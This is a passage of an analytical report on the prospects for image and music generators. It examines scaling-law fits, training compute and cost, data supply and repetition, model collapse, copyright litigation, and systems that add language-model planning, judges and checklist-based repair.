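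The ABRA results show how uncertain such estimates can be, because the measurements fit a high floor and a floor near zero about equally well. The fit with a floor of 0.3874 included the smallest model, of 60 million parameters, which Chickering and colleagues regard as an outlier and leave out of their main results. Without it, the same method gives $A$ = 1.2, $\alpha$ = 0.0140 and a floor of 0.0052. Keeping the smallest model but dropping the largest raises the floor to 0.4623. The first two fits give almost the same loss at 10²² FLOPs, 0.597 and 0.596, and would still differ by only 0.005 at 10²⁴.

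A floor of nearly zero can't be right, because the network will always have to guess some of the noise. So the curve must flatten eventually, but the data don't show where. Liang and colleagues' formula has no floor, and their much larger test run still matched it.

Losses from different studies can't settle the matter either. ABRA's largest model has a loss below the floor that Yin and colleagues estimated, but the two teams used different autoencoders and training pictures, so their losses aren't comparable. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), from the Chinese company Tencent, reports on seven image models with 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters. The best model size and amount of data followed power laws there as well.

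### What the remaining loss might contain

Even if a model's loss were within a few percent of the lowest achievable value, the remaining gap might matter a great deal, because the contents of a scene, like the hands of a watch, account for very little of the loss.

Henighan and colleagues trained autoregressive models on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. The loss measures how much information, on average, someone who already had the model would still need to reconstruct a picture exactly. They measured it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and estimated that it could not fall below about 6,800 nats per picture.

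They also measured how much a caption helped. A model with about a billion parameters gained roughly 8 nats of information about the picture from an average caption, which is about 0.1% of the floor. A model that didn't use the caption would therefore have a loss only about 0.1% higher, although it would be useless as an image generator. Putting the horse on top of the astronaut could change the loss even less.

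The comparison is rough. Many web captions contain little information about the picture, and modern models work on compressed latents that omit some of the fine detail, so the prompt probably accounts for a larger share of their loss. But that share would have to grow enormously to become large.

Henighan and colleagues also tested whether models kept learning about what pictures contain as they neared the floor. They trained the 32-pixel models further to name the main object in a photograph. Above about 10 million parameters, the loss for generating pictures began to level off, but mistakes in naming objects kept falling along a smooth power law. Models of the same sizes that had not first learned to generate pictures did not show this pattern. The researchers concluded that much important information lies in the "last few bits" above the floor.

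Chickering and colleagues found something similar in diffusion models using a different method. They froze each ABRA network and trained a simple classifier to name objects from the network's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy also improved predictably with computing power. Both results support the continued-progress view because they suggest that a model can keep learning about the world even when its loss is barely changing.

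Neither result proves that the model will draw better. A network can learn to recognise a bicycle long before it can draw one with the chain in the right place, and the network in Henighan and colleagues' test also had labelled examples to learn from. The last part of the loss could also be mostly texture, perhaps with a few rare objects. To find out whether drawing improves, researchers would have to train a series of models with losses close to the floor and have people count the correct pictures on hard prompts. The published scaling studies mostly report only FID, CLIPScore and GenEval, which cannot be used to answer this question.

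Models can't reach the floor exactly. By Henighan and colleagues' formula, coming within 1 nat of it would take about 10²³ FLOPs for 8-by-8-pixel images and about 10⁴⁶ for 32-by-32-pixel images. But nobody needs a model that gets the probability of every small detail right.

### Training budgets and the room to grow

Image models have used far less computing than the largest language models, at least where developers have published figures. Most of these developers report GPU time, which has to be converted into FLOPs. At 40% of its maximum speed, an Nvidia H100 does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs a day. The older A100, which Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion, does about a third as much.

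| Model | Published budget | Approximate FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | 150,000 A100-hours | 7 × 10²² |
| Z-Image-Turbo (2025) | 12,400 H100-days | 4 × 10²³ |
| Largest ABRA model (2026) | – | 10²² |
| Chimera (2026) | 600 H100-days | 2 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.1 405B, a language model (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The language model Llama 3.1 took about 90 times as much computing power to train as Z-Image-Turbo, an open-weight image model from Alibaba. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 language model, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, more than a thousand times as much as Z-Image-Turbo. Image developers could therefore use a hundred times as much computing power, or more, without exceeding the largest existing training runs.

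This comparison may overstate how much room the leaders have left to scale up. Alibaba designed Z-Image-Turbo to be cheap, and OpenAI and Google may already have spent far more on their image models. Those models also build on language models, and it isn't obvious how much of a language model's training to include in the total.

From Stable Diffusion 1 to Z-Image-Turbo, the computing power used for training grew only about sixfold in three years, while the pictures improved enormously. Much of that improvement must have come from other sources, such as better data, better networks and additional training after the main run. This is reassuring for people who fear that computing power will run out, but it also means that we can't tell from the record since 2022 how much a hundredfold larger run would help.

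Improved network designs can get better results from the same computing power. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a network that received the text through a separate pathway cut its loss by 8.5% for every tenfold increase in computing, compared with 6% for their standard design. Chimera, which has 11 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion of them for each token, needed 7.3 times fewer FLOPs than a conventional 2-billion-parameter network to reach the same training loss. Ge and colleagues report that Chimera's scores on GenEval and a similar test were competitive with those of Z-Image-Turbo, which took about 20 times the GPU time. Both tests are now easy, so the two models may differ more on difficult prompts.

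The next table estimates what larger runs would cost if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The estimates cover only the final training run, not failed experiments, data or staff. The last two columns extrapolate the two ABRA fits well beyond the budgets Chickering and colleagues tested.

| FLOPs | H100-days | Rent | Loss if the floor is 0.387 | Loss if the floor is 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 290 | $14,000 | 0.597 | 0.596 |
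| 10²³ | 2,900 | $140,000 | 0.579 | 0.577 |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | $1.4 million | 0.564 | 0.559 |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | $14 million | 0.549 | 0.541 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | $140 million | 0.536 | 0.524 |

Large AI companies can easily afford the compute in the first four rows, and several could afford the fifth. Increasing compute a thousandfold from 10²² FLOPs would lower the loss by 8% or 9%, depending on the fit. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a 14% fall came with a very visible improvement, so this smaller fall could well be worth $14 million, but it could also improve mainly texture.

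Running the finished model may be a bigger obstacle than training it. By the ABRA formula, the best network for 10²⁵ FLOPs of training has about 72 billion parameters and must be trained on about 15 billion pictures. With 50 steps, and two predictions per step for guidance, it would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to generate one 512-pixel picture. That would take 37 seconds on an H100 and cost about two cents. If OpenAI used such a model for the 4 billion pictures its users make each week, generating them would use more computing power in a day and a half than training the model did.

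Companies therefore have a strong reason to train a smaller network for longer. Doubling the tokens per parameter at the same training budget would shrink this network to about 50 billion parameters. If the ABRA result holds at that size, the loss would be less than 0.5% higher. Networks like Chimera, which use only some of their parameters at a time, and methods that need fewer steps would reduce the cost further.

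## Could training data set a limit?

A much larger training run for an image model would require enough pictures as well as enough money. There are probably enough pictures for runs much larger than those published today, although there may be too few of unusual scenes. Music is scarcer than pictures, and a few companies own much of it.

### How many pictures a larger run needs

The rules of thumb of six FLOPs per parameter per token and 200 image tokens per parameter give an estimate. A network with $N$ parameters should train on $D=200N$ tokens, which takes

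$$C\approx 6ND=1200N^2$$

For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs, $N$ is about 29 billion parameters and $D$ about 5.8 trillion tokens. At 1,024 tokens per 512-pixel picture, that makes 5.6 billion views, counting repeats of the same picture.

| FLOPs | Parameters | Image tokens | Picture views | Passes over LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 9 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 billion | 0.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 29 billion | 5.8 trillion | 5.6 billion | 1 |
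| 10²⁵ | 91 billion | 18 trillion | 18 billion | 3 |
| 10²⁶ | 290 billion | 58 trillion | 56 billion | 10 |

For 10²⁵ FLOPs, the fit to the ABRA runs gave a slightly lower figure of 15 billion pictures, because those networks use somewhat more than six FLOPs per parameter per token. Training a smaller network on twice as many tokens per parameter, with the same budget, raises the estimate of 18 billion views to 25 billion.

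LAION-5B, in the last column, is a public list of 5.85 billion captioned pictures that a German non-profit released in 2022. It would be enough to train a model at 10²⁴ FLOPs without repeating a picture, and that is more computing power than the published figure for any image model in the previous section. Training with a hundred times the computing power also takes only ten times as many picture views.

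The total number of pictures in the world is far larger. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that people take a couple of trillion photographs a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the internet may hold close to 10 trillion images and about 10 trillion seconds of video. These estimates are very rough. Villalobos and colleagues counted ten years of photographs at that yearly rate, and most photographs stay on people's phones. Many public pictures are also useless for training. LAION's team threw out roughly 90% of about 50 billion candidates because the caption didn't match the picture well enough. But even if developers could use only 1% of 10 trillion pictures, they would have 100 billion, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs without repeating any.

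Models are more likely to run short of pictures of uncommon scenes than of pictures overall. Another billion photographs of watches set to 10:10 would hardly help a model draw one set to 3:20. Pictures of a cup on a spoon or a rabbit chasing a tiger are also rare, and collecting more of the web adds them only in proportion to their current share. Tenfold growth might bring ten times as many examples, but that would still be very few.

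### Using pictures more than once

Developers already train on the same images more than once. Chickering and colleagues used a pool of 100 million images. Their largest model went through it nearly eight times, while some smaller ones did not finish a single pass. The losses still followed one smooth curve, so this much repetition did no obvious harm.

To find out how far repetition can go, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive ones on small collections of text, for up to 800 passes. They used a formula from earlier work on language models, in which each further pass over the same data is worth a little less than the one before. If there are $U$ different tokens and the model makes $E$ passes, the training is worth as much as

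$$D'=U+U R\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

fresh tokens. The constant $R$ determines how quickly the value of repetition runs out. It was about 15 for autoregressive models in the earlier work, and Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated about 500 for diffusion models. The table shows what the formula gives.

| Passes over the same data | Worth in fresh passes, autoregressive | Worth in fresh passes, diffusion |
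|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 14 | 29 |
| 100 | 16 | 91 |

The likely reason is that a diffusion model gets a different exercise each time an example is repeated. Training these text models hides a new random selection of words on every pass, whereas an autoregressive model always predicts the same next word from the same earlier ones. Similarly, training an image diffusion model adds new noise to each picture on every pass. By this formula, ten passes over LAION-5B would be almost as good as 58 billion different pictures. But the experiment used no pictures, and its largest dataset had only 100 million tokens, so applying the result to a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs is a big extrapolation.

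*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from video. The researchers trained a 135-million-parameter diffusion model on dashcam clips, keeping the number of clips viewed at 12.5 million while reducing the amount of distinct footage. Cutting the footage from 5,500 hours to 55, which meant about 200 passes through it, raised the loss from 0.0939 to 0.0980. With 5.5 hours and nearly 2,000 passes, the loss was much worse.

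Besnier and colleagues call repetition below about 200 passes harmless, which is a little generous. The 0.0041 increase in loss from repetition is not trivial, since halving the network's size raised the loss by 0.0055 in their other tests. Driving footage is also unusually uniform, so fifty-five hours may include most of what happens on a road, but 1% of the web's pictures would leave out many rare things.

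Larger models seem to tolerate less repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) revises the formula for language models by adding a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns its particular examples instead of what they have in common. The penalty grows faster than the number of repetitions, and is steeper for larger models and smaller collections. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found that the time a diffusion model can train before it starts memorising grows in proportion to the size of the collection. A model should therefore manage about as many passes over a large collection as over a small one before it starts memorising.

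That number can be very high. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a model with 109 million parameters began to generate new pictures properly at about 1,000 passes and to memorise at about 10,000. The paper calls the period in between a "slop" phase. Even after 125,000 passes, a smaller model showed only early signs of memorising. The three or ten passes in the first table are far fewer, although a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might start memorising much sooner.

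Higher resolution also reduces the number of pictures needed, because each one provides more tokens. At 768 pixels a side, a picture has 2,304 tokens and the best ratio is about 247 tokens per parameter. A run of 10²⁵ FLOPs then needs about 9 billion views, half as many as at 512 pixels. Chickering and colleagues conclude that computing power, not data, limits training at high resolution. But high-resolution pictures are less common than small ones, so the usable stock shrinks too.

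Video is another large source of training images. People upload more than 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. Villalobos and colleagues count each second as one picture, but a ten-second shot of a person talking contains little more information than a single photograph. Video is probably more useful for the physical scenes that models still get wrong, because it shows how a hand closes around a cup or how water leaves a jet.

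### Training on generated pictures

Developers can also make the pictures they lack. To get a watch showing 3:20, they can have a program render a 3D model of a watch at every minute of the day, from many angles, with captions that are certain to be correct. Epoch AI points out that synthetic (computer-generated) data already helps in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Clocks, dice and lettering are similar, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a stack of furniture would stand up or whether a face looks bored.

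Generating a whole training set with a diffusion model would take a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimates that synthetic text would roughly double the computing needed to train a language model. With an image network sized for 10²⁵ FLOPs of training, generating 15 billion pictures would take more than 20 times as much computing as the training itself. Using models that generate a picture in only a few steps would greatly reduce this, as would using each picture several times. It makes more sense to generate only the rare scenes than the whole set.

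Better-looking pictures aren't necessarily better training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used open image models released between 2022 and 2025 to make 500 pictures of each of 200 kinds of object. They trained a separate network to name the objects in each model's pictures, then tested it on real photographs. The newer the image model, the worse the network did, even though newer models followed prompts better. The newer models' pictures were too alike and covered fewer of the ways real objects appear. More detailed prompts helped, but those came from descriptions of real photographs, which a developer short of photographs wouldn't have. The experiment didn't train any image generators, so it doesn't show how much this loss of variety would harm the next image model.

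### Model collapse

A worse possibility is that generated pictures spread across the web and get into training sets by accident. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe what they call model collapse. When each model learns from the output of the one before, rare things disappear first, and eventually the output hardly varies.

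Chance alone can start the process. Suppose one in a million of the current model's pictures shows a left-handed violinist, and the next model trains on a million of those pictures. The probability that none of them shows one is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, and in that case the next model has no example to learn from. Over enough generations, almost everything rare disappears this way, and each model's errors add to the losses.

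Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by its predecessor. The model got clearly worse, but only slightly so when they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues found that image models lose quality or variety within a few generations unless each generation gets enough fresh real data. *Model Collapse* (2026), an essay on art made with generative models, reproduces a test in which Matyás Boháček and Hany Farid retrained Stable Diffusion over six rounds, starting from a collection of images that was half generated.

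Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments throw the old data away. On the web, new pictures join the old ones. They compared the two cases mathematically with a series of simple linear models. If every generation's data replaces the last, the error after $n$ generations is about $n$ times that of the first. If the data accumulates, each generation makes up a smaller share of the total, and the error is at most

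$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times that of the first, however many generations follow. Their language models behaved much like this, getting worse when the data was replaced and staying as good or better when it accumulated.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues got less reassuring results with images, from a series of autoencoders trained on 200,000 photographs of faces. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, the models eventually produced practically the same face every time. When the output was added to the earlier data, the decline was much slower but didn't stop, and details such as glasses disappeared. The result may not apply to current image generators, which are much stronger than these models.

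Researchers still disagree about how little generated training data can harm a model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause collapse and that larger models are more prone to it. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that repeated training can stay stable if the first model is good and each round includes enough real data. New real and generated pictures are being added to the web at the same time, and *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) says theorists have studied this case comparatively little.

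The amount of generated material is large. OpenAI's users make about 200 billion pictures a year, or about as many every ten days as LAION-5B contains. The yearly total is perhaps a tenth of the number of photographs people take, though it is unclear how many of either reach the public web. Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully generated music tracks a day, roughly a third of all new deliveries.

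Even so, a sudden collapse of commercial models seems unlikely. Developers choose their data, while most of the experiments trained each model on whatever the previous one produced. People also tend to post the generated pictures that came out well, which filters what ends up online a little. Collections from before 2022 contain hardly any modern generated pictures, so developers can go back to them, although these collections lack anything that has appeared since. A gradual loss of variety is more plausible, and votes between pairs of attractive pictures would be a poor way to detect it.

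### Copyright and licences

Copyright lawsuits may also cut developers off from pictures that are plentiful. Artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in January 2023. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed that September. The main question in these American cases is whether copying works to train a model is "fair use", which needs no permission. By the end of 2025, no American court had decided this for an image or music generator. In June 2025, a judge ruled that Anthropic's training of language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A developer can therefore be liable for how it obtained its data even if training on that data is fair use.

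In November 2025, two European courts differed within a week on whether AI models contain copies of their training data. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. The High Court ruled that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, since the model doesn't store the pictures. A Munich court then held that OpenAI's language models did contain copies of song lyrics, because they could reproduce them. Memorisation is a legal problem as well as a technical one, which gives developers another reason to remove duplicates from their training data.

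The leading companies don't publish their training data, so it is hard to tell whether the lawsuits have reduced what models learn from. Image models improved quickly while the cases were going on, so any loss of data did not stop progress. Epoch AI expects copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text available, but possibly more on the best sources, whose owners can afford to sue or demand a licence. The same probably applies to pictures.

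A ban on unlicensed training would be a serious setback but probably not a ceiling. OpenAI has licensed pictures from the stock library Shutterstock, and Adobe trained its Firefly models mainly on its own stock library and out-of-copyright works. Large stock libraries hold hundreds of millions of pictures. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs would go through 500 million pictures about 36 times. By Prabhudesai and colleagues' formula, that would be about as useful as training once on 35 times as many new pictures. If the formula holds for pictures, a developer could train a very large model on licensed pictures alone. The model would be worse at generating ordinary snapshots, current celebrities and film characters, which stock libraries cover poorly or not at all.

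### Why music is scarcer

Large streaming services offer about 100 million tracks. At three and a half minutes each, that is 21 billion seconds of music. Epoch AI estimates that there are 500 billion to a trillion seconds of public audio of all kinds. Much of the rest is speech, so developers of English voices still have plenty of data to use. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours, less than a two-thousandth of the lower estimate.

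The 100 million tracks come to about 0.5 trillion tokens at the rate YuE2's language model uses, which is 25 tokens per second of audio. The largest known collections of text for language models had about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A more detailed codec would produce many more tokens, but from the same songs. Repeating the data may also help less, because many music models are partly autoregressive. By the formula above, training such a model repeatedly on the same data is worth at most as much as training it once on 16 times as much fresh data.

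Suno may already have used much of the music available for training. It told a court in 2024 that its training data included practically all reasonably good music files on the open internet, tens of millions of recordings. If so, further gains in music would have to come mainly from using the same songs better. Suno's improvement since v4.5 suggests this can work, unless the newer versions had a large new source of songs.

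A bigger difference between music and pictures is that ownership of music is more concentrated. Universal, Sony and Warner account for roughly two-thirds of recorded music revenue, so they can withhold much of the best-known music from AI developers. All three sued the start-ups Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both start-ups the following month, while Universal and Sony continued their case against Suno.

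These settlements included licences, and they affected users as well as training. Udio stopped letting people download their songs while it prepared a licensed service. Under its agreement with Warner, Suno was to release new licensed models in 2026 and retire the old ones. If v6 was trained mainly on licensed recordings, the switch did not stop Suno's songs from improving. Licences from large record companies will help less with the many musical traditions that current models neglect, because much of that music is outside the companies' catalogues or was never recorded.

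## What can improve besides the size of the image model?

Even if bigger training runs and more pictures stopped helping, developers could still improve the captions that models learn from, the instructions models receive, and the way finished pictures are checked. Most of this work relies on language models, which are also improving. The large measured gains come mostly from automatic tests with short, precise prompts. When people compared the pictures, the gains were much harder to see.

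### Better captions

An image model learns what words mean from the captions in its training data. If a photo of three cups has the caption "my kitchen", the model learns nothing about the word "three" from it. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI trained a separate model to describe pictures in detail and used its captions for 95% of the training examples. The other 5% kept their original captions, to keep the model used to ordinary human wording. *DraCo* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists a GenEval score of 0.67 for DALL-E 3 and 0.55 for SDXL, which came out two months earlier. The models differed in other ways too, so captions may explain only part of the gap.

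Better language models can produce better captions without any new photographs. NVIDIA used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to caption the training pictures for Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, an image model from November 2026, and had the largest reject captions that didn't match the pictures. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 374 million pictures. Another image model, Z-Image, generated 48 million of them.

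Wang says long captions have helped more with the overall scene than with small details, and points to a model called FIBO as one response. Its developers trained it on long captions that always list the same attributes, such as lighting and composition. A user can then change the lighting and leave the rest alone.

### Planning before drawing

A model trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, but most people type only a few words. This is probably part of why prompt rewriting raised FLUX.1-dev's score so much in the GenEval audit. A language model can also work out what the picture should contain, which more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score on GenOlympiad.

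Combining an image model with other models can greatly improve results when a prompt depends on facts about the world. In NVIDIA's system, a large language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, plans the picture, searching the web if necessary. Nemotron-Labs-Image then generates up to four versions, and another model picks the best. On WISE, a benchmark that uses such prompts, the image model scored 46.3 alone and 88.6 within this system, slightly above Nano Banana Pro's 87.6.

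Chen and colleagues didn't test the parts of the system separately, so picking the best of four pictures may explain some of the gain. But an image model that lacks a fact will rarely draw it correctly by chance. Planning and search therefore probably matter most here.

### Models that both read and draw

Developers can also build the language model into the image generator. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that started as a language model, so it didn't have to learn the meaning of words from scratch. It can take much longer prompts than models with a separate text encoder.

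Nemotron-Labs-Image also started as a language model. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It generates pictures autoregressively from a codebook of 196,560 entries. NVIDIA released the weights for non-commercial research on November 25, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

Without help, it scores 46.3 on WISE, hardly better than the 45.3 of Z-Image, which has a separate text encoder. Starting from a language model evidently gave the image model little knowledge it could use in pictures. Written instructions from a larger language model helped far more. But this is only one model, and it is rather small for a language model.

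A model that can read pictures can also check its own work. Jiang and colleagues' method, DraCo, uses ByteDance's Bagel, which can both read and generate images. Bagel first makes a small draft, 384 pixels a side. It then compares the draft with the prompt, writes down any correction, and generates the final picture at full size. When asked for a white orange, for example, it drafted an ordinary orange, identified the wrong colour and corrected it. Before the researchers trained Bagel on 240,000 examples, it often failed to apply such corrections or produced an entirely different picture.

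DraCo raised Bagel's GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.86, while planning in words alone raised it to 0.82. On a harder version of the test, DraCo raised the score only from 0.37 to 0.40, and planning in words lowered it to 0.35. A model may have trouble correcting the same pictures that it has trouble drawing.

### Learning from a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For Nemotron-Labs-Image, NVIDIA generated 32 pictures per prompt and had a vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, score each one. Agreement with the prompt counted for 70% of the reward and image quality for 30%. Training then used each picture's advantage over the others for the same prompt:

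$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the picture's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four pictures have rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the first picture more likely and those of the others less likely.

Comparing pictures that are equally good teaches the model nothing, so NVIDIA skipped prompts where the best and worst pictures were less than 2 points apart on a 10-point scale for how well they matched the prompt. As the model improved, more prompts fell below this threshold and the average reward levelled off. The researchers then switched to longer and harder prompts, which produced useful differences again. A plateau during training may therefore simply be a sign that the prompts have become too easy. NVIDIA illustrates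 the improvement with selected pictures rather than test scores, so its size is hard to judge.

A single reward also doesn't identify the mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, introduce a method called Hindsight Twins that trains on the specific correction. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows three. A vision-language model, called the critic, spots the mistake and writes a more detailed prompt with a gap for the number, perhaps adding a mossy log and sunset light. The researchers fill the gap once with "four" and once with "three", add noise to the failed picture, and let the image network predict a velocity for each version. The training target is

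$$v^{*}=v(c)+\lambda\,w(t)\,\big[v(\text{four})-v(\text{three})\big]$$

where $v(c)$ is the prediction for the user's own prompt, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $w(t)=2t$ gives more weight to the noisier stages, when the layout forms. The log and the sunset are in both versions, so the subtraction largely removes them and leaves the number.

Training with the new method on 800 other prompts raised Qwen-Image-2512's automatic score for whole prompts on GenEval 2 from 31.8 to 49.0. Its score from a judge in a different family of models also rose, from 48.8 to 62.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the automatic score to 27.4 with one picture per prompt and raised it to about 38 with four. The new method helped the small FLUX.2-klein model less, raising its score on a separate split of the test from 23.5 to only 25.4.

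### Choosing and repairing pictures

The simplest way to use more computing power on a request is to draw many pictures and keep the best. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, tried this with a larger version of FLUX.2-klein. Picking the best of 32 pictures raised its GenEval 2 score from 34.2 to only 41.6.

Their own method works much better. A language model turns the prompt into a checklist once, and object detectors and other tools check each item in the picture. The system usually edits the picture to fix a wrong colour or number, and usually draws a new picture from a reworded prompt if an object is in the wrong place. It stops when every item passes or after 32 attempts. This raised the score to 71.5, with an average of 13.6 attempts.

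Without any editing, the system still scored 64.0. The image model could therefore produce many more correct pictures than the best-of-32 result suggests if it got varied wordings of the prompt and a good checker chose among the results. The checker could also improve a lot. In an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed to recognise 38% of the requirements that pictures met, which can lead to needless redrawing.

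The gain nearly disappears on more natural prompts. On 600 prompts from UniGenBench++, the score rose from 81.1 to 83.3, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Mun and colleagues also had people compare 800 pairs of pictures without knowing which method had made which. The prompts came from DrawBench, a varied set of 200 published in 2022. When judging how well the pictures matched the prompt, people preferred EPIC's 46.7% to 54.1% of the time, depending on what it was compared with. None of these differences was significant, even against a single unaided picture.

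This is partly because the checklist covered every requirement for 98% of GenEval 2 prompts but only 74% of DrawBench prompts. DrawBench may also contain fewer of the long lists of requirements that EPIC handles best. A 37-point gain on GenEval 2 doesn't mean people will notice a comparable improvement in their own pictures.

### Agents that use tools and write code

An agent is a language model that decides on a series of steps and carries them out with tools. *COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents control of ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image pipeline by connecting boxes. The agent can change the prompt, treat regions of the picture separately or add another round of refinement. It also examines the result and saves successful procedures to reuse.

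The table compares GenEval 2's automatic scores with and without help. The starting scores in the ComfyClaw rows differ even though the image model is the same, probably because the agent also sets up the first attempt.

| Image model | Kind of help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | Best of 32 pictures | 34.2 | 41.6 |
| FLUX.2-klein | EPIC | 34.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Hindsight Twins training | 31.8 | 49.0 |
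| Z-Image-Turbo | ComfyClaw with Gemma 4 E4B | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | ComfyClaw with Qwen3.6-35B | 36.5 | 58.2 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | ComfyClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image | Nemotron agents | 31.7 | 52.6 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image | GPT-6 agents | 31.7 | 65.4 |

Even with help, these models are still behind GPT Image 2, which scores 81 on this test. But GPT Image 2 can also reason about a request before drawing, so it isn't an unaided image model either.

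Agents can also write code that draws the picture, an approach that beat every image model on GenOlympiad. NVIDIA's system does this for web pages, charts and slides. It displays the result, looks for faults such as overlapping text, repairs the code responsible, and keeps the new version only if it is better. On BizGenEval, a test of commercial designs, the system scored 64.7 with NVIDIA's agents and 86.0 with GPT-6, compared with 83.2 for GPT Image 2.

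Code is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether a program runs. NVIDIA trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write drawing code, partly with reinforcement learning. When the model had to recreate charts, the share of its programs that ran rose from 49% to 85%. This approach is much less useful for portraits and landscapes, which are hard to describe as code.

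### Does progress in language models carry over?

Language or vision-language models now write the captions, plan the picture, score it during training and check the result. Image generation could therefore keep improving even if larger image networks stopped helping. The best evidence is that replacing NVIDIA's agents with GPT-6, while keeping the same image model, raised the GenEval 2 score by 13 points and the BizGenEval score by 21. This seriously weakens any argument for a ceiling that relies only on the limits of training image networks.

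But a newer or larger language model doesn't always help more. With Z-Image-Turbo, ComfyClaw gained 22 points from Qwen3.6-35B, slightly more than the 20 it gained from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller Gemma 4 E4B added only 3 points. An agent may need to be good enough to spot and repair mistakes, but beyond that point the image model may limit the results.

The gains are also smaller on broader tests. On Qwen-Image-Bench, which includes realism and anatomy, Nemotron-Labs-Image scored 46.4 alone, 51.3 with NVIDIA's agents and 52.5 with GPT-6, compared with 65.2 for GPT Image 2. A language model can write a prompt that specifies a hand with five fingers, but the result still depends on how well the image model draws hands.

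Most of these gains therefore come from the system around the image model. That may not matter to people who use ChatGPT, since they get the whole system, but it matters for forecasting because such gains require extra computing power for every picture and are limited to mistakes that a language model can describe or a checker can detect. Hindsight Twins is an exception, because its training changes the image model itself and requires no extra computing power when someone uses the model.

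### Judges and uniform style

Training on a judge's scores or corrections can also teach an image model the judge's habits. When Li, Chen and colleagues let the critic rewrite prompts freely, it added a setting or lighting that nobody had asked for in 59% to 74% of its revisions. To measure the effect, they told the critic to put warm sunset light in every scene. Models trained with two earlier methods then produced sunsets in 82% to nearly 100% of test pictures, compared with 1% to 3% before training.

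The GenEval 2 score doesn't penalise an unrequested sunset, so a model can improve on the test while its pictures become more alike. This can also happen without a deliberately biased critic. In one run with an ordinary critic, warm light appeared in 4.5% of the revised prompts, but the trained model put sunsets in 26% of its pictures.

Hindsight Twins improved the scores while keeping sunsets at about their original rate, even with the biased critic. It also held its gains over twelve rounds of training on Qwen-Image-2512, while an earlier method that learned from the critic's rewriting fell from 48.4 to 42.9. So learning from a judge doesn't have to make style uniform. But developers have to check for uniformity, because someone who votes on a single pair of pictures can't tell that all the others have a sunset too. Learning from a judge may be one reason Adamkiewicz and colleagues found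 less variety in newer models' pictures.

### Porikli's case against relying on size

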